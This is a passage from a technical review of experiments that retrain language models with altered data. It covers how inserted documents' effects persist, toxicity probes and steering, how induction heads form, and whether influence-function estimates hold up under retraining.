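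The effect varied too much from one document to the next to identify individual training documents reliably. A single threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of held-out documents caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. But 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect. Using an official run with a different data order as the reference, instead of the exact twin, left the estimate at 0.0221 and raised the number of pairs needed only to 14. An exact twin therefore seems convenient but not essential for measuring an average effect over many documents.

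Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe. The average effect of a single exposure fell to 70 percent of its original size after fine-tuning on example conversations, rose again when the models trained on pairs of answers with one marked as preferable, and ended at 89 percent. The effects of individual documents changed more than the average did. A document's effect before post-training correlated only weakly with its effect afterwards (0.32), so post-training partly changed which documents had the clearest effects.

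### Effects on related documents

Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.042 nats per token relative to the twin, nearly twice the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained from its own inclusion. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 nats and StackExchange posts gained 0.007. Scientific papers, which gained the most, also made up about 90 percent of the inserted tokens.

Some of this shift may come from differences in hardware and software rather than the data. The Allen Institute trained the twin on 256 processors, while Banaei and colleagues used 16, with different software settings for parts of the calculation. Two official runs, on 256 and 64 processors, differed by only 0.0001 nats on average on text that neither had trained on, which suggests that the number of processors matters little. But those runs shared most of their software settings, so the settings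 could still matter. Repeating the original stage on Banaei and colleagues' system, without any insertions, would measure how much the system contributes. The within-pair effect is less exposed to this problem, because any general shift should affect both partners alike.

A single document usually has little effect on others. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing the same two groups of models on a different document:

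infl(x → y) = average M(y) over models trained with x − average M(y) over models trained without x

For most test documents, no single training document had a noticeable influence. The strongest pairs were nearly identical copies of a news story, with scores up to 0.378. Reports of the same event in slightly different words scored lower, for example 0.067 for two accounts of an ice hockey match. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and Banaei and colleagues measured log-likelihood, so their figures aren't comparable. Thousands of papers with tiny individual effects could together produce a large shift in the model's predictions on other papers.

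The gain also depends on the form of a text. Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX source of a group of papers into the training data, then measured the effect on text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers. The effect on the PDF text was about 35 percent as large as on the LaTeX text, with a confidence interval of 10 to 53 percent. Much of the gain apparently depended on the papers' exact wording and symbols.

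### Why only one of the studies found an effect at the end

Sample size alone could explain why Banaei and colleagues detected a lasting effect and Speck and Shepard did not. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 updates retained 21 percent of their peak effect at the end of training. If Speck and Shepard's passages had retained the same share of their gains, the remaining effects would have been about 0.008 and 0.009 nats, far too small to detect reliably with eight seeds. Banaei and colleagues' average effect of 0.0221 nats would also have fallen just below the lower of Speck and Shepard's two detection limits. Banaei and colleagues had thousands of pairs, so they could detect an average effect of little more than 0.001 nats.

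The timing of the insertions also gives reason to expect less to remain in the smaller models.

| | Speck and Shepard | Banaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Point of insertion | 2% of the way through training from scratch | Throughout mid-training, after 4 trillion tokens |
| Learning rate at insertion | 0.0006 | 0.000074 or less |
| Learning rate at the end | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Later training | 2.4 billion tokens | Up to 50 billion tokens |

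Most of Banaei and colleagues' documents were followed by more training tokens than Speck and Shepard's passages were, so the amount of later text can't be the explanation. The learning rate is a likelier one. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that retrieves web pages by generating their identifiers, and reports that forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. That sum is about 3.1 for Speck and Shepard's passages. It is at most 0.9 for Banaei and colleagues' documents, and about 0.2 for one inserted halfway through training. Learning rates in models of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

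Other evidence suggests that timing matters. Lesci and colleagues found that data order and learning rate determined how strongly the Pythia models memorised a text, and Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late in training tended to be easier to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' run, late documents had smaller peaks but were forgotten more slowly. These two effects nearly cancelled out, but they might not under a different learning-rate schedule.

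Text length also matters, because averaging over more tokens gives a steadier measurement. Speck and Shepard's passages had 194 tokens, while Banaei and colleagues' full papers averaged almost 9,000. When Banaei and colleagues used only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the chance of ranking an inserted paper above a held-out one was 59 percent. It rose to 73 percent with 4,096 tokens, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing. But StackExchange posts, which averaged only about 800 tokens, were the easiest to detect, at 96 percent, because their scores varied less from post to post.

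The two experiments also measured different kinds of variation. Speck and Shepard tested the same passages in eight sets of models, so they measured chance differences between runs better than differences between texts. Banaei and colleagues tested thousands of texts in one treated run. Speck and Shepard note that testing another pair of passages would have taken as long as adding another seed, about 9.8 hours per run, and would have been better evidence of whether the result holds for other texts. Also inserting the same passages near the end of training would directly test how much the timing matters.

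## What changes inside the model

A change to the training text can affect a model's predictions only by changing its weights. Most counterfactual experiments measure only the predictions, but some researchers also compare the insides of models trained with and without the change. They hope to explain results that they can't explain from behaviour alone, such as why a model trained on toxic text can be easier to detoxify. There is less evidence about these internal changes than about behaviour, partly because it is hard to tell which part of one model corresponds to which part of the other.

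### Matching the parts of two models

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If x is the list of activations that enters the block, K and V are its two weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function, the block computes:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K works only with the same-numbered row of V, and the two rows form a hidden unit. Swapping two units moves many weights to new positions but doesn't change the output. A block with ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and real blocks have thousands of units.

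Models trained with different random seeds usually arrange their units differently, so a probe or direction found in one model is of little use in another, even if the two give nearly the same answers.

Measures such as centered kernel alignment can compare layers regardless of how their neurons are ordered, but they give only one similarity score for a whole layer and don't identify what changed. Runs that share a seed or a checkpoint are easier to compare because their matching parts start with the same weights. If the change to the data is small, an attention head will often do the same job in both runs.

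Changing the training data can shift a role from one attention head to others, even when the seed and data order stay the same. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this on small models in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. In a model with 14 million weights, the heads kept their roles. In one with 160 million, a head that had helped to copy earlier text lost 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while other heads gained. Tracking only that head might have suggested that the new data had damaged copying. Comparisons are safer when they use measures that don't depend on which head has which role, such as the accuracy of probes trained separately on each model.

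### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a text from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe learns a weight for each number in the list and a constant b, and answers "yes" if:

w · h + b > 0

To build a probe for toxicity, researchers run the model on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless and record the activations. They fit the probe's parameters, w and b, on most of the texts and measure its accuracy on the rest. The language model's own weights stay the same.

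High accuracy on new texts means the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still not use that information when it generates text. The probe may also have learned to detect something that occurs alongside toxicity in the labelled texts, such as swear words, rather than toxicity itself.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe's accuracy is even weaker evidence of how a model organises its information. A wide layer computes many functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth quantity, even if the layer's weights are random. In a simulation, they generated inputs from two hidden numbers and fed them to an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

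They propose also running the prediction backwards, from the properties to the activations:

reverse R² = 1 − (variation in the activations that the properties leave unexplained ÷ total variation in the activations)

A value near 1 means the chosen properties account for almost everything the layer represents. In the simulation, an untrained network with 1,024 units scored about 0.2, while networks trained to output the two numbers scored 0.78 or 0.99, depending on the weight decay. Ordinary probes did almost equally well on all of these networks.

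The team then tested DINOv3, a large image model, on drawings of people and animals. Probes of the trained model's activations explained 88 percent of the variation in the figures' positions. For an untrained copy, they explained 33 percent, or 66 percent with a better-tuned probe. The positions explained only 18 percent of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2 percent in the untrained copy's. Training increased the share of the model's activations related to position, but most of what the model represented was something else.

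These tests used image models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to later work. A model can represent a property reliably with only a little of its total variation, so a low reverse score doesn't mean the property is absent.

The criticism applies less to counterfactual experiments. If two models have the same design, random features should help their probes about equally, so a difference in accuracy is evidence that the data changed something. But the difference doesn't show that the property has a clear direction of its own, or that the model relies on the property.

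### Adding toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to study how toxic training text affects a model. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the corpus. For each mixture, they trained two models with different seeds.

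Toxicity probes trained separately on each of the 384 attention heads were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the models trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in those trained with none (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached unusually high accuracy with the toxic text. Comparing the full distributions of accuracy avoids having to match individual heads between models. The interval seems to reflect variation among heads, though, and two runs per mixture are too few to show much about variation between runs.

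Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity had become less entangled with other features. They define a feature's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. For example, if three features share a plane and lie as far apart as possible, each has an entanglement of 0.5. Low entanglement is useful because it lets a developer suppress one feature without disturbing others.

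The direct evidence for this comes from a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve features, each a repeating sequence of symbols. As the team added training data for the rarest features, those features' entanglement fell towards the average for the others. The team trained ten models on each mixture, so this result is unlikely to depend on one seed. For OLMo-1B, the team inferred lower entanglement from higher probe accuracy. But accuracy could also have risen because toxic and harmless texts moved further apart along an equally entangled direction. Measuring the overlap between toxicity and other features in both models would distinguish these explanations.

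Li and colleagues tested whether toxicity became easier to suppress in practice. They used inference-time intervention, or steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths on prompts from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to check for general damage.

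| Steering | ToxiGen, clean / 10% toxic | RTP, clean / 10% toxic | Loss in nats, clean / 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With steering of the same strength, it was less toxic, but medium and strong steering also damaged it more, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the toxic-trained model still had a large advantage, since weak steering reduced its toxicity further than strong steering did in the clean model, at a much lower loss. On RTP, the advantage was much smaller. Medium steering of the toxic-trained model gave a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering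 of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have made steering work better on that test.

The benefit extended beyond steering. After training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, the model pretrained on 10 percent toxic text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the clean model scored 38.9, with almost the same loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, the gap was under two points.

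These results support the claim that the added text made detoxification easier, but they don't show that better internal representations were the reason. The team compared probes at 25 percent toxic text, but steering worked best at 10 percent. The added posts also lengthened training, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion at the highest share, and brought in informal forum writing as well as toxicity. Training another model on the same amount of harmless forum text would separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of longer training and informal writing.

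### Tracing a mechanism to its training text

Chen and colleagues looked for the training text that produced a known mechanism, induction heads. These heads continue a sequence by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two heads together do this. In the sequence A B C A B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records in the activations at C that the previous token was B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token.

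The team retrained the Pythia architectures with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the official settings but saving checkpoints much more often. At each checkpoint, they gave the model short random sequences repeated once and measured how strongly each head attended to the correct earlier token. In the smallest model, this score rose sharply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. They searched for influential samples only around the rise, because searching all of training would have taken too much compute.

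For each training sample z in that period, they used an influence function to estimate how much the sample had strengthened the head:

influence of z = −(gradient of the head's copying score) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

The two gradients are the directions in which small changes to the weights would most increase the copying score and the loss on z. H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse adjusts the estimate for that curvature. Training on z moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, so a positive result means that the sample should strengthen the head. The team used only the head's own weights in the calculation, which takes much less computation than using the whole model but misses effects that reach the head through earlier layers.

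The highest-ranked samples contained repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX, database rows and long strings of the same few characters. When a phrase recurs within one sample, the model can predict it by copying from the context. The earlier finding that repeated data damages induction heads concerns a different kind of repetition, in which whole documents recur thousands of steps apart and the model can predict them only by memorising them.

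To test the estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained the models with roughly the top tenth of samples removed or duplicated. In the removal runs, the samples stayed in their batches but didn't contribute to the weight updates, so the data order was unchanged. In the addition runs, the team inserted extra copies shortly before the head formed or while it was forming. The smallest model received 100,000 extra samples at step 900. Control runs removed or duplicated the same number of random samples.

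Removing the high-ranked samples delayed or weakened the head in all four models, and duplicating them made it form sooner. The random changes had little effect. A stricter control used samples that matched the high-ranked ones in repeated two- and three-token phrases, source and entropy. The high-ranked samples still had the largest effect, so simple repetition did not fully explain it. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

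The selected samples mainly affected how quickly induction heads formed. Treated runs and their matched controls eventually reached similar scores, and the score still rose when the team left out 95 percent of all samples during the critical period. Induction heads can therefore form without any particular small group of documents. Copying earlier text helps the model predict many kinds of text, and it helps more often when the text is highly repetitive.

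The team also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve later predictions:

in-context-learning score = loss at the 500th token − average loss over the first 50 tokens

A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. If the loss averages 5.0 nats over the first 50 tokens and is 3.5 nats at the 500th, the score is −1.5. The score improved in runs where induction heads formed sooner and worsened in runs where they formed later.

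The experiment shows that the training data affected both induction heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they acknowledge that repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other parts of the model. The in-context learning score also improves if a model gets worse at predicting the first 50 tokens. Reporting the losses on early and later tokens separately would show whether this happened.

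Disabling the heads in finished models gives some independent evidence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) — 

a study of eight small open models — reports the effect of switching off each model's strongest induction head. In-context copying clearly got worse in three of the models, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much damage or more. In *Reading Without a Reader*, the conclusion is accordingly narrow: induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they needn't be the main contributor. Switching off the induction heads in Chen and colleagues' treated runs and twins would show how much of the difference between them depends on those heads.

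Chen and colleagues also generated artificial samples with the same kinds of repetition. They had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 highest-ranked samples and write programs to produce new examples. Inserting these raised the induction score by 10 to 16 percent in the four models. Patterns from the smallest model produced a larger gain in the largest model than the largest model's own patterns did (about 10 percent compared with 3 percent). The team also traced influential samples in OLMo 2 1B and 7B but didn't retrain those models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million weights.

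### Inserting documents that define and use new terms

Copying is only one way to use a prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying gives the wrong answer. A prompt might define the endings "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many, and give "zud-or-um" as the word for one big "zud". The model must then produce the word for many big "wugs". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while imitating the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

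The team continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, for about a billion tokens. In the treated run, they replaced 3 percent of the text with synthetic documents that defined endings and then used them. The invented words in these documents differed from those in the test. At the start, the copied answer received 82 percent of the combined probability that the model gave to the copied and correct answers. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, that share was close to zero, and the model wrote the full correct answer 56 percent of the time. By the end, it was almost always right. The model trained on ordinary text still favoured copying, and the two models' losses on other text differed by less than 0.001 nats.

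In one control, natural passages that defined a term and later used it had no such effect, so exposure to definitions was not enough. In a smaller model, the team successfully trained the heads that favoured copying to ignore the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct answer. Synthetic documents also worked when every combination they required had already appeared in the same document with another word. The model apparently needed practice at answering from temporary definitions, but not at producing unseen combinations.

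The documents taught this skill quickly but didn't speed up in-context learning in general. When the team trained small add-on sets of weights for five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the models did well on the endings test but showed no reliable gain on other tests of combining rules. Fine-tuning on a separate set of exercises, which the team made by rewriting real documents, improved classification with made-up labels by 4 to 18 percentage points on three datasets but didn't change scores on the endings test. In both cases, the models mainly got better at the particular way of using the prompt that they had practised.

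### Whether later checkpoints learn less well

The effect of inserting a document may also depend on the model's state at that point in training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that models concentrate their processing in fewer hidden units as pretraining continues, and that this makes new facts harder to learn.

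They treat each row of V in the feed-forward block as a stored memory. The value of f(x · Kᵀ) for that row is a coefficient that determines how much the memory contributes to the output. The team averaged the size of each coefficient over 2,000 training texts, then divided by the layer's total to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1. A layer's knowledge entropy is:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

The model's knowledge entropy is the sum of its layers' entropies. A layer with four memories that contribute equally has an entropy of 1.39. If one memory contributes 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the entropy is 0.94. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of the first OLMo models, in both the 1 billion and 7 billion weight versions.

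To test how learning changes during pretraining, Kim and colleagues continued training from different checkpoints on medical abstracts and inserted Chang and colleagues' invented passages ten times. Later checkpoints improved less on questions about the passages and lost more accuracy on six general tests. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining had the best final scores. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

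These high correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The entropy of the models' attention and predictions also fell. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened on the final checkpoint by scaling up the weights behind the less active half of the memories. The modified model generally learned more and forgot less, while making those memories even less active had the opposite effect. This is better evidence, but the scaling also changed the size of the weight updates, which could affect learning by itself. The modified model also did worse than earlier checkpoints with similar entropy, so low entropy can't be the whole explanation.

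The results seem to conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, who found no clear difference in how much early and late checkpoints gained from each exposure. The conflict arises partly because Chang and colleagues recorded the peak within 50 steps of an exposure, while Kim and colleagues tested the model after all the training, when some of the gains had faded. A late checkpoint could gain as much as an early one at first and then lose more of it. However, Chang and colleagues didn't find that later checkpoints forgot faster.

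The training conditions also differed. Chang and colleagues continued with ordinary pretraining text, and their latest 7B checkpoint came well before the end of the run. Kim and colleagues included the final checkpoints, where the learning rate had fallen furthest, and resumed training them at a higher rate on a new subject. They saw the same pattern with general web text and with other learning rates and batch sizes, so no single setting seems to explain it.

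To resolve the disagreement, researchers could train early, middle and final checkpoints on the same passages at the same learning rate, and compare each with a copy trained without those passages. They would need to record the peak gain after every exposure and the gain that remained at the end. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied continued training and not pretraining itself, and using the original pretraining text would also address that limit.

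### Correlations that retraining could test

Other researchers have connected training data with a model's internals without changing the data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. They asked whether a single linear formula could stand in for the model's own processing of a whole relation:

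o ≈ W · s + b

In this formula, s is the model's internal representation of the subject, such as a country, and o is the representation from which it predicts the object. The team estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They used the formula to edit a subject's representation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of edits that produced the intended answer.

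Across relations, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. The score was usually above 0.9 once that average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The timing of the co-occurrences made little difference in the OLMo models. But a model can answer correctly without such a formula. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B named the constellations of 84 percent of stars, although the causality score was only 44 percent. Each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average.

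The name "causality score" can mislead, because the edits test what the representation does in a finished model, not what produced it. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how regular their answers are. To test whether frequency is the cause, researchers could invent several relations, randomly assign each one a number of co-occurrences per pair, from a few hundred to several thousand, and retrain the model with documents about them written in the same style. Each name should appear equally often overall, so that only the pairing varies. If the thresholds are causal, the linear formula should start to work at roughly those numbers of co-occurrences.

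*LMEnt* makes a similar study possible at smaller scale. It trained twelve models with 170 million to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia and marked where each person, place or organisation appears, including indirect mentions such as "the team". For frequent facts, the models were more often right if the training text named both the subject and the answer outright, and the difference was largest for facts that appeared in more than 1,000 pieces of text.

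Explicit names could help the model learn a fact, or the texts that use them could be clearer in general. To separate these explanations, LMEnt suggests replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining. The change would lengthen some documents and make the names more frequent, so a good control would add the same names elsewhere, where they don't help state the fact.

The team also tested whether a prompt could override what a model had learned, for instance by stating that Rome is the capital of France and then asking for France's capital. This worked best for facts whose subject and original answer had rarely appeared together in training. Testing whether frequent exposure makes a fact harder to override might not require any new training, because Wei and colleagues had already inserted invented biographies into the training data for Hubble's models, each repeated a randomly assigned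 number of times. If it does, prompts that contradict a biography should succeed less often at 256 copies than at 16.

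## Checking estimates of data influence by retraining

Retraining a model once for every document in its corpus would take millions of runs, so researchers often use an influence function to estimate a document's effect from a single trained model. Chen and colleagues used influence functions to trace induction heads to training samples, and Dai and colleagues used them to choose which sentences to remove from a corpus. Both teams then retrained models to check their estimates. More recent studies focus on this check, with mixed results.

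### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how much the loss on a query q, such as a test sentence, would change if training had left out one example z. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n examples. The gradient of the loss on z measures how strongly z pulls on those weights. How far they would move without that pull depends on the curvature of the average loss, written H. A small pull moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply. The estimate combines these quantities, much as Chen and colleagues' formula for induction heads did:

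estimated change in loss on q = (1 ÷ n) × (gradient of the loss on q) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

A positive result means that leaving out z would raise the loss on q, so z helped the model to predict q.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a training value y is (w − y)² ÷ 2. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 puts w at their mean, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that leaving out the 6 would move w by −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula treats the removal as a tiny change, which is a poor approximation when the example is a third of the data but a good one when it is one of a million.

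The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. Developers of language models usually stop training earlier, and the loss often stays flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the standard repairs make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. H also has about 16 quadrillion entries for a model with 125 million weights, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

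The formula predicts the result of a retraining run, so the natural test is to retrain.

### Whether the methods find the right training text

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations. GradSim ignores curvature and measures how closely the gradients of the query and the training example align. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients and gives less weight to directions that many queries share. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices and is, in theory, the most faithful of the three.

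The team sampled between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each grammatical property, they trained one GPT-2-style model on the whole sample and another on the same sample without the sentences that had the property. The table shows how much the second model's accuracy rose or fell, in percentage points, on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences.

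| Property | Example | 68M | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | −23.2 | −9.6 | −4.7 | −6.8 |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | −9.2 | −2.5 | −11.5 | −14.2 |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore | −16.0 | −15.0 | −27.0 | −32.0 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | +3.6 | −2.7 | −44.2 | −25.1 |

The researchers then selected the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the full model had apparently learned to get these right from the removed sentences. For each pair, the three methods ranked five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The two sentences share most of their words, so the subtraction should cancel most of the influence that comes from those words.

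The next table shows the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the largest corpus.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Words like "anymore" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. BM25, the keyword search that Nadkarni and colleagues used to match documents, needs no gradients, yet it found reflexive sentences every time and did as well as the best method on question word order.

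Many of K-FAC's other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". So a low score in the table doesn't necessarily mean the estimate was wrong.

The subtraction also requires an incorrect version of the sentence, which someone investigating an ordinary model output usually won't have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for quantifiers and question word order, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

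For facts, the team used multiple-choice questions and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under three different wordings. They filtered the 5.6-billion-token corpus and, separately, a 4.8-billion-token copy of Wikipedia. Filtering lowered accuracy from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on the 601 facts with enough support in the first corpus, and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia. TrackStar ranked the training text best, with K-FAC close behind, but at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences in the first corpus and 26 percent in Wikipedia contained both parts of the fact. Those rates are still far better than chance, since only a tiny share of all the sentences contained both.

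Of the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked highest, 66 percent mentioned only one part of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods scale every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

Chance may have affected which facts Sindlinger and colleagues analysed. For the first corpus, the filtered model lost 52 of the full model's correct answers but gained 30 new ones. For Wikipedia, it lost 261 and gained 158. The team attributes the gains to the removal of competing wrong answers, such as "Warsaw" in questions about other capitals. However, they trained each model only once and shuffled its data separately, so some answers would have changed anyway. If chance accounts for many of the gains, it probably accounts for many of the losses too, and no method could trace those losses to the removed sentences.

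The reflexive results raise a related doubt, that the methods may partly have measured how similar two sentences are rather than what the model learned from them. With 68 million tokens, the filtered model gained 312 sentence pairs and lost 276, so there is little sign that the model learned anything from the removed sentences. Yet the methods found reflexive sentences more often in the small corpora than in the largest one. To check for a similarity effect, the team compared queries that the model had learned from the removed text with those it hadn't. The methods generally did better on the learned queries, as they should, but the difference was small for reflexives and question word order.

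### Removing what each method ranks highest

A stricter test removes the documents that a method ranks highest and measures how much the retrained model's performance drops. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran this test on fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million weights on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples, then chose 50 facts it had learned from them. According to the dataset's labels, 11,522 examples stated those facts.

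Each method ranked all the training examples for each fact. The team removed 11,522 of the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again from the same starting model. They repeated this with eight seeds for the gradient-based methods and three for the first two rows of the table. Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients without correcting for curvature, EK-FAC is a refinement of K-FAC, and TRAK uses compressed gradients and its own approximation of the curvature. The revised versions use a different loss, explained below.

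| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed (%) | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100 | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choice | 76 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Grad-Dot, published | 8 | 7 | 3.1 |
| TRAK, published | 13 | 8 | 4.2 |
| EK-FAC, published | 17 | 30 | 10.9 |
| Grad-Dot, revised | 17 | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, revised | 24 | 40 | 11.7 |
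| EK-FAC, revised | 27 | 44 | 15.3 |

Removing every example that stated the facts did much less damage than removing the examples EK-FAC chose, even though the second removal left most of the fact-stating examples in place. The last column, which covers other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, partly explains why. EK-FAC's selection included examples that teach a model how to answer a whole type of question, and without them the model got worse at the entire relation. The damage to the 50 facts was still about three times as large as the damage to the similar ones, so the loss of a general skill can't be the whole explanation.

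The small drop in the first row may have the same explanations as a pretrained model still stating a fact after a narrow removal. One is that the model could have learned about the facts in earlier training. The team didn't rule this out, because before fine-tuning they checked only that the model's first answer to each question was wrong.

Yu and colleagues measured these drops against control models that they retrained with nothing removed. The controls got 86 percent of the 50 facts right on average, with a range of 80 to 92 percent across seeds. The team had chosen facts that the original model got right, so other runs missed some of them, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' unaltered repeats. If Yu and colleagues had used the original model as the baseline, removing the fact-stating examples would have seemed to lower accuracy by about 23 points instead of 9.

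The revised versions change how much each token counts. Cross-entropy loss gives a token less weight the better the model already predicts it. If p is the probability of the correct token:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

When the model predicts a token with 99 percent confidence, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a hundredth of the other loss's gradient. By the end of training, the model often predicts the words that state a well-learned fact this confidently, so they barely affect the document's score. The revised versions leave out the factor (1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability, when they score the training examples.

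The team had discovered the problem using invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. When one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first 88 percent of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, only 7 percent of its 50 top-ranked documents were right. EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 percent, while BM25 found all the right documents. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundancy, but they also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model made 200 passes over the single documents and only 4 over the sets of 50. Fewer passes may explain some of the decline. With the new loss, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, EK-FAC found every right document in both cases. On a harder task about sorting objects by their properties, it averaged only 55 percent.

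However, BM25 did worse than gradient-based methods on *DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark that tests whether methods can find the training text behind a fact. Yu and colleagues point out that the benchmarks use different training text, questions and tasks, so it is impossible to tell why the results conflict.

### When removing the top-ranked examples changes little

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee applied the removal test to general habits instead of facts. This experiment also used fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training and trained a small set of add-on weights on 25,000 examples from its developers' fine-tuning data. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

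The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, linear probes, a comparison of activations, and a language model that scored each example. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained. Removing the top 10 percent by any of these rankings did not reliably work better than removing examples at random, except on refusal. Only about 0.2 percent of examples contained "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet after retraining the model told users their feelings were valid as often as before.

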